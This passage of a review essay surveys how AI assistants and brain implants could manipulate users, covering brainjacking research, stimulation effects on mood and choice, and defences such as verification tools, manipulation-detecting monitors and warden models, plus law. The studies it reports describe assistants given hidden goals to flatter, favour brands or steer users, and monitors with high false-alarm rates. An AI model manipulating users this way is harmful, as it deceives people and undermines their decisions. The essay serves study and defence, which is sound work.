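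*When Certificates Fail* (2026) asks whether a neural-interface model could learn a goal that conflicts with its user's welfare even if nobody attacks the system. For example, a decoder trained to get as many words right as possible might favour common phrases and often miss the unusual ones that make a person sound like herself. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) points out that decoding, feedback and the user's learning affect one another over time. The user might therefore start choosing sentences that the decoder handles well.

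Users can catch many of these errors if they see the text first. Harrell can use an eye tracker to correct a sentence before the computer speaks it, according to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. The sentence then seems to be his in the ordinary sense, because he meant to say something and accepted the result after seeing it. But correcting takes effort, and a user mid-conversation may let a sentence through because it is close enough. Harrell's listeners are even less able to tell when a sentence is wrong, since the system speaks in a copy of his own voice.

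Users have less authorship over replies that software suggests than over words decoded from their brain activity. In 2025 Antonio Regalado described in *MIT Technology Review* how Bradford Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, tried software that listened to a conversation and offered him things to say. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, the software suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose that joke although he hadn't thought of it himself. Choosing from a menu was much faster than spelling out a reply, so he had a strong reason to accept a suggestion that was merely good enough.

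Whoever writes that menu could influence what a user says, and perhaps what she thinks. The biased writing assistants described earlier shifted the opinions even of people who could type freely. A person who needs suggestions to keep up with a conversation may accept more of them, but she has also had a lot of practice noticing when a machine gets her words wrong. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger in BCI users.

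An implant that only records can still influence its owner's beliefs if its software shows her information about herself. In an Australian trial reported in 2013, 15 people with epilepsy had implants that estimated their risk of a seizure and showed it with coloured lights on a handheld device. Someone who falsified the lights could have made a person believe that a seizure was coming, or that it was safe to go swimming. Such tampering is more like the edited notes file than mind control, but it would be harder to spot, because she couldn't check the warning against her own memory.

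### Taking over a stimulator

In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the word "brainjacking" for gaining unauthorised control of a brain implant. They focused mainly on deep brain stimulators. An attacker who knew nothing about the patient could switch off the stimulation, drain the battery or damage tissue. An attacker who knew the patient's condition and the location of the electrodes might impair movement, cause pain, or alter emotions and impulse control. Pycroft's team inferred these possibilities from the known side effects of treatment and didn't attack anyone's implant.

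Intruders can gain access to at least some devices. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues reported that a widely used stimulator and the device that programs it exchanged messages without encryption or any check on the sender, and they demonstrated attacks using inexpensive radio equipment. To cause a particular change in mood or behaviour, an intruder would also need to find the settings that produce it. A doctor may need many appointments to find settings that help a patient, even though she can examine him and ask how he feels. An intruder would usually have to search without that information.

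Simulations add little to this evidence. Sergio López Bernal and colleagues modelled a few hundred nerve cells, loosely based on the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision, and simulated attacks that overstimulated or silenced some of them. The attacks disrupted the cells' normal firing. The results show how a disturbance might spread through a small network, but not whether an attacker could change moods or beliefs, which the model did not include.

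There is no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously taking over a person's brain implant. An attack could have gone unrecognized if its symptoms were mistaken for a device fault or a worsening illness, but criminals who want money have easier methods.

Stimulation also removes the link between trust and vulnerability on which the four-step argument depends. A person can protect herself from an assistant's lies by believing nothing it tells her, but distrusting an implant doesn't stop its electrical pulses from reaching her brain. If an intruder changed the settings of two similar patients' implants in the same way, we would expect the same effect on both, even if only one of them trusted the device.

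Dependence on a brain stimulator can still make a patient vulnerable to coercion, as distinct from manipulation. If someone turns off the stimulator of a woman with severe Parkinson's disease, her stiffness and tremor can return quickly. An intruder could threaten to do this unless she paid him.

### How stimulation changes mood, intention and choice

The clearest effects are on mood. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. Within seconds after doctors turned on one contact of an electrode in her brain, she began to cry and said that she no longer wanted to live. The feeling lifted less than 90 seconds after they turned it off. Other contacts on the same electrode relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without affecting her mood this way, so the effect depended on small differences in location.

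Stimulation can also produce something closer to motivation. Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported in 2013 that when they stimulated one brain area in two people with epilepsy, both felt that a challenge was coming and felt determined to get through it. Pretending to stimulate the area had no such effect. The feeling had no particular goal, though one patient made sense of it by comparing it to driving into a storm.

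Michel Desmurget and colleagues studied seven people who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive. Stimulating an area further forward made patients move without wanting to, and they denied having moved. A person's sense of what she intended can therefore differ from what her body does.

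People may also invent reasons for an action that stimulation has caused. In 1969, José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and looked around whenever Delgado stimulated a certain part of his brain. When asked why, the patient gave reasons such as looking for his slippers or having heard a noise. If this is common, stimulation could produce false beliefs indirectly, because people would treat the urge as their own and then explain it. But this is evidence from one patient, and his belief was only about why he had turned his head.

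Choices are harder to control. In a 2007 study by Michael Frank and colleagues, people with Parkinson's disease tended to rush difficult decisions when their stimulators were on, whereas people normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. Stimulation affected how they decided without favouring either option. In 1992, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked healthy people to choose which index finger to move, and tried to influence the choice with a magnetic pulse from outside the head. A pulse over the area that controls movement made people slightly more likely to choose the hand on the opposite side of the body, but only when they responded within about a fifth of a second.

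Doctors have reported larger changes in individual patients. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 59-year-old Dutch man who had a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months after treatment began, he developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash, whose music he had never particularly cared for. He went back to his old favourites whenever the stimulation stopped. This looks like a change in preference and not just in a single choice. But nobody had intended the change, and nobody would know how to reproduce it in another patient.

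In another Dutch case, from 2004, stimulation let a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease move but also made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Doctors couldn't find a setting that relieved his immobility without causing mania. They turned the stimulator off, which left him calm but almost unable to move, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. In Harry Frankfurt's terms, he didn't endorse all the desires that stimulation gave him, but he preferred having them to being bedridden.

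Cases like these are unusual, and doctors are more likely to publish a strange side effect than an uneventful treatment, so a randomised trial gives a better idea of what usually happens. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues reported in 2018 on 251 people with Parkinson's disease, about half of whom had received stimulators. After two years, that half had fewer problems with impulsive and compulsive behaviour than those who received only medication. Stimulation let them take lower doses of drugs that can cause those problems, which probably explains much of the benefit. The trial shows that stimulation doesn't generally make people impulsive, but it can't show what an intruder could do, because the doctors were trying to avoid harm.

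### Whether stimulation can plant a belief

Making someone sad, restless or reckless by stimulating her brain is much easier than making her believe that her sister has stolen from her. Changing the activity of a large group of cells can produce a mood, but a specific belief depends on what she knows about her sister, money and stealing, and it has to fit with her other beliefs. Researchers don't know how any one person's brain stores such a belief, so they would not know which cells to stimulate even if they could reach them all.

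The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield came closest to producing specific experiences by stimulating the brain. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot reported that 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated during surgery had experiences such as hearing a familiar song or seeing a scene that seemed to come from their past. Penfield couldn't choose what they experienced. The patients knew they were in an operating theatre and generally didn't mistake what they heard or saw for something happening around them.

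More recent work gives researchers a little more control. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tested patterns of stimulation linked to particular kinds of picture in 14 people with epilepsy. In about a fifth of cases, the stimulation changed how well people remembered pictures they had seen, but it did not create new memories. Researchers at MIT created a false memory in mice in 2013, making them fear a box in which nothing bad had happened to them. They had first genetically modified the mice so that light could reactivate the cells involved in remembering that box. The experiment shows that planting a simple memory is possible in principle, but no human implant works this way.

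Stimulating the part of the brain that handles vision can already deliver a specific message. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues reported in 2020 that sighted and blind people could recognise letters when electrodes traced the letters' shapes on this area. An intruder could in theory spell out a lie this way, but the person would have the same defences as someone reading a screen, because she would read the letters and decide whether to believe them.

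The more realistic danger is a crude change of mood combined with ordinary persuasion. If an intruder could make the teacher anxious and then have her assistant warn her about burglars, she might find the warning more convincing. Implants that respond to brain activity could make the timing easier. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern linked to her symptoms and stimulated her brain when it appeared. Even with her help, her doctors needed days of testing with temporary electrodes to find the right pattern and the right place to stimulate. No experiment has tested whether stimulation makes people easier to persuade of something false.

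### Whether direct intervention in the brain is a special wrong

Many people feel that altering a brain without consent is worse than altering a notebook or slanting an answer, even if the results are similar. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union already recognises a right to "physical and mental integrity". Philosophers disagree about what the right to mental integrity protects, and whether a brain implant threatens it in a way that other tools don't.

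In 2014, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defended a distinction between direct and indirect interventions. An indirect intervention, such as an argument or an advertisement, reaches a person through her senses, so she has some chance to notice and assess it. A direct one, such as a drug or an electrical pulse, acts on her brain without giving her that chance. The distinction explains why it would be wrong to secretly stimulate the teacher's brain until she felt optimistic about an operation, even if the operation was a good idea.

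Some indirect influences also leave people little control. Most of the people who wrote with a biased AI assistant didn't notice the bias, and warnings didn't protect them. A person with a stimulator may be in a better position if she knows that the device can affect her mood and can ask someone to check its settings. How much control a person has over an influence seems to matter more than whether it reaches her brain through her senses. Direct interventions usually leave people less control, which is a good reason to be suspicious of them but not to assume that they are always worse.

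Vera Tesink and colleagues (2024) apply the extended mind thesis to the right to mental integrity. They point out that most defences of this right assume that the mind is in the brain. If notebooks and phones can also be parts of a mind, the right protects them too, and interfering with them may violate it. Brain implants would then not pose a uniquely serious threat to mental integrity. The right might even protect an implant, because the implant could be part of its user's mind.

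Someone who thinks that the mind stays in the head can reject this conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't imply that all violations are equally serious. Erasing one line of Otto's notebook and erasing his childhood memories might violate the same right, just as a pinch and a stabbing both violate a right to bodily integrity. As with Levy's weaker parity principle, we would still need to ask how much each act harmed the person, whether the person could detect it and whether anyone could undo it. Altering a brain may be worse in all these respects, even if the mind extends beyond the brain.

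The argument about protecting implants applies to a real case. A woman in the Australian epilepsy trial came to feel that she and her device had become one, and that it had made her more confident and more herself. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had tried to keep it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook discussed her case in 2023 and suggested that a forced removal like this could violate a person's human rights. If the implant was part of her mind, surgeons removed part of her mind because a business had failed. Someone who holds the embedded view can say instead that she lost a tool she had come to depend on for her safety and her sense of who she was. On either view, the company has a duty to plan for its own failure before it implants a device in anyone.

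## What protects people who depend on these tools

Depending on a tool would be safer if any of the four steps in the argument no longer held. Users could check more of the tool's output, or get better at recognising planted content when they check. Companies could give manipulators less access, and users could find and undo the changes that manipulators still manage to make. Most experiments so far concern checking and recognition.

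### Getting people to check

A button for checking an answer helps only people who press it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the assistant more credible when its style was more conversational, apparently because they were then less inclined to think of it as a machine without human judgement.

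Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some had to press it, while others could choose, and nearly half of those with a choice pressed it (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who pressed the button.

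People who chose to use the check may have been more suspicious to begin with. Every answer was false, so the experiment also can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or only makes them trust the assistant less. Half the participants skipped the check, so even a perfect one wouldn't have protected them.

Giving people a search engine doesn't solve this problem either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot showed everyone its answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up wherever they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited, but they still followed wrong answers. Whether they checked depended less on the answer than on the person, including how much that person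 trusted chatbots in general. Some always checked and others never did, so extra checking tools may mostly help those who were already careful.

Yazan and colleagues also found that frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33) but knew more about them (0.41). People who knew more did better when the chatbot was wrong. This fits Costello's finding that habit and trust have opposite associations with how far an AI can move someone's beliefs.

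Cognitive forcing makes every user stop and think by adding a step, such as committing to an answer of her own, that she must complete before she can accept or even see an AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. However, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

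Some questions seem to protect users from overreliance better than others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before accepting or rejecting the draft, some had to look for unstated assumptions in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the task feel more demanding, but users thought the what-if questions helped them more. A company that chose between the two by asking its customers would probably pick the less protective one.

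Money and immediate feedback also made people reject more wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment. But nobody pays the retired teacher to check her assistant's answers, and she may never find out which ones were wrong.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

People who do check need to know what to look for. AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate model detects a manipulative message. To test it, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant had instructions to use a tactic such as flattery or favouring a brand in ten of its 28 replies. For example, it described one hotel warmly and gave a single flat sentence to another that was cheaper and had better reviews.

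Without the dog, people followed 71.7% of the slanted suggestions. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Another group had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, a form of cognitive forcing. They followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. People who were briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand followed about 60%, but this reduction could also have been due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

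The warnings didn't make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a message that actually was. The warnings may have changed people's choices just by making them hesitate.

DISARM, an interface from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, gives users detailed warnings about manipulative chatbot replies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a harmful belief, such as one that would encourage them to take big financial risks. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies for them. Clicking a label highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden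 aim it might serve.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3. People with DISARM didn't need to confront the chatbot to resist it. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

This result is much better than the one for biased writing assistants, where warnings had no effect. Like the warnings about altered files, DISARM gave people something specific to look for. That may explain the better result, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

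DISARM also relied on labels that no real user would have. The manipulative chatbot supplied them by recording the tactic it was about to use before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text instead, but gave up. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, and an AI classifier agreed with them at no more than 0.11.

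Neither experiment included an honest assistant, so we don't know whether people who saw the labels became better at spotting bad advice (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms) or just stopped believing anything the chatbot told them (a stricter criterion).

### A second AI as a guard

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation. Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present and which files to let a program read. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the decisions and was honest in the other two. It achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time when people had no warden and 30.4% when they had one.

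The cost was that people with a guard also turned down some good advice. When the AI was honest, they made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether the guard is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and suppose that giving in to manipulation does *R* times as much harm as missing a piece of good advice. The guard does more good than harm when

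35.0 × *m* × *R* > 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a guard is worthwhile only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is 50 times worse than the other mistake, about one in 200 is enough. The teacher might therefore want a guard for decisions about her savings or her operation, but not for recipes.

False alarms are a related problem. AI Watchdog's detector caught about 87% of the scripted manipulative messages in the group with dismissable warnings, but it also flagged about 23% of the other messages. If only one message in 1,000 were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 260 false alarms for every real one, and most people would soon ignore it.

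A guard also has trouble detecting manipulation that resembles ordinary advice. In Wachowiak's experiment, the guard was least effective in the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. It also misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. The paid comparison of two care agencies would probably be just as hard for a guard to classify.

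The teacher would also have to trust the guard. Whoever controlled it could use it to make her doubt good advice, or have it stay silent about bad advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion that needs its own independent audits. People seem ready to trust one; after a few conversations, Wachowiak's participants rated their trust in the guard at 3.9 out of 5 on average. They also might not notice if it went wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had resisted an assistant's false claims went on to trust it as much as others trusted a helpful one, unless they got feedback confirming that it had been wrong.

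Two models can also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

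Yazan's participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web searches did not. A second AI is probably most useful against a falsehood that someone has planted in only one product. It gives less protection against errors that most models make or a false web page that both assistants read, and very little against a company that runs both.

The guard doesn't have to be as capable as the manipulator. In Wachowiak's simulations, where other models played the users, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a guard, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as themselves. A model small enough to run on the teacher's own computer might be enough, and it could read her conversations without sending them to another company. However, the simulated users' behavior was a poor predictor of how real people behaved.

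### Changing the assistant

Developers can also make the assistant less likely to mislead users. Reducing its tendency to agree with them should help, since this sycophancy can strengthen false beliefs even in careful people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs rationally but didn't know that the chatbot tended to agree with them. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often these users became confident in false beliefs.

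A chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question, according to a working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute described by the Associated Press (2026). For example, it would turn "My sister is stealing from me" into "Is my sister stealing from me?" Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, though it could still mislead people with true facts.

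Some models already respond to delusions much more safely than others. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined replies that offered emotional support to users with delusions. Among the open-source models tested, 73–81% of these replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for two proprietary models. Such tests can mislead because researchers usually run them through a programming interface rather than the chat window people use, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences in model behaviour between the two. In the chat window, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did.

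Developers have also published rules for their models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told a model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis, which would rule out the slanted comparison of care agencies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rejects flattery and optimising for reliance, and accepts dependence only if the person would endorse it on reflection. These rules address the right problems, but a company can change them, training may not make a model follow them, and a user who sees only her own conversations can't easily tell whether it does.

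### Limiting access to brain devices

People can't block a stimulator's pulses by distrusting them, so the makers of brain devices have to keep intruders out. An implant should verify that equipment is authorized before accepting its commands, and should encrypt the data it sends. It should also have no more connections than it needs. A stimulator that doctors adjust twice a year doesn't have to be reachable over the internet between adjustments. Fixed limits on the strength of stimulation would reduce the harm an intruder could do.

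Strict access rules can get in the way of medical care. If the teacher collapses in another city, a doctor there may need to adjust her implant without knowing the password. Eduard Marin's team, which found the unprotected stimulator described earlier, proposed that the implant create a secret key from a signal in the patient's brain and send it to the doctor's equipment through a separate private channel. The two devices would then not need a password in advance.

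Users also need some control. A person with a speech implant should be able to see a sentence before the computer speaks it, and to confirm important answers another way, such as with eye movements. A person with a stimulator should be able to return to settings that she and her doctor have approved, because an off switch alone could be dangerous for a patient with severe Parkinson's disease.

Since 2023, the United States has required companies seeking approval for an internet-capable medical device to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. It is hard to say how many attacks such measures prevent, because there are no documented attacks on patients' brain implants.

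### Undoing changes afterwards

The teacher can restore her notes file from a backup, and if she can see a list of what her assistant has stored about her, she can delete a false entry. A record of when each entry changed, and who changed it, would be more useful because she wouldn't have to rely on recognising a forgery, but someone has to keep that record safe and she has to read it.

Beliefs are harder to restore than files, since few victims of manipulation will get a correction as prompt as the one in Costello's experiment. Restoring the file also doesn't help if the teacher has already had the operation. For decisions she can't reverse, a waiting period or a conversation with someone who doesn't use the same assistant would protect her better than a backup.

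### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law against manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

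Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make manipulation easier by giving more control over what a person perceives. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a game that uses a brain-reading headset to extract private information such as bank details, much as Martinovic's team did.

The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. The recital mainly covers serious damage to health or finances, and it exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. It does include harm that builds up over time, and the provider need not have intended it. If an assistant used deceptive techniques to drain the teacher's savings over a year, Article 5 could well apply. It would be harder to apply if the assistant made her slightly more favourable to one political party each month, because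 she would have lost neither money nor health, and it would be hard to identify any one decision that the assistant had caused.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and also covers data such as eye movements that companies use to infer mental states. But it isn't binding, and it concerns neurotechnology rather than chatbots.

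Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over the brain data it had kept. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. The case showed that the amendment can have practical effects, but it concerned who may keep brain recordings and did not address whether anyone had influenced Girardi's thinking.

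At least four US states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) have extended their privacy laws to neural data. California's law gives people some control over how companies use such data, but excludes anything a company infers from other information. If a headset recorded that the teacher was anxious about burglars, the law would cover the recording, but it wouldn't treat the same finding as neural data if her assistant had worked it out from her messages.

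The table applies these rules to an assistant that gradually shifts a user's opinions without breaking any other law.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover the gradual shift? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding, in application since 2025 | Only with a banned technique and significant harm |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in 2025, not binding | No, unless the assistant used neurotechnology |
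| Chile's constitution | Binding, amended in 2021 | Doubtful, since the amendment singles out brain activity |
| US state neural data laws | Binding in at least four states | No, they regulate data |

Lawmakers have good reason not to ban gradual influence on opinion, because newspapers, teachers and friends have it too. They can more easily target concealment. EU consumer law already forbids traders to hide paid placement in search results. A similar rule for the wording of an assistant's answers would let the teacher know that one care agency had paid for its flattering description. But the book experiment suggests that a label alone might not stop her from choosing that agency.
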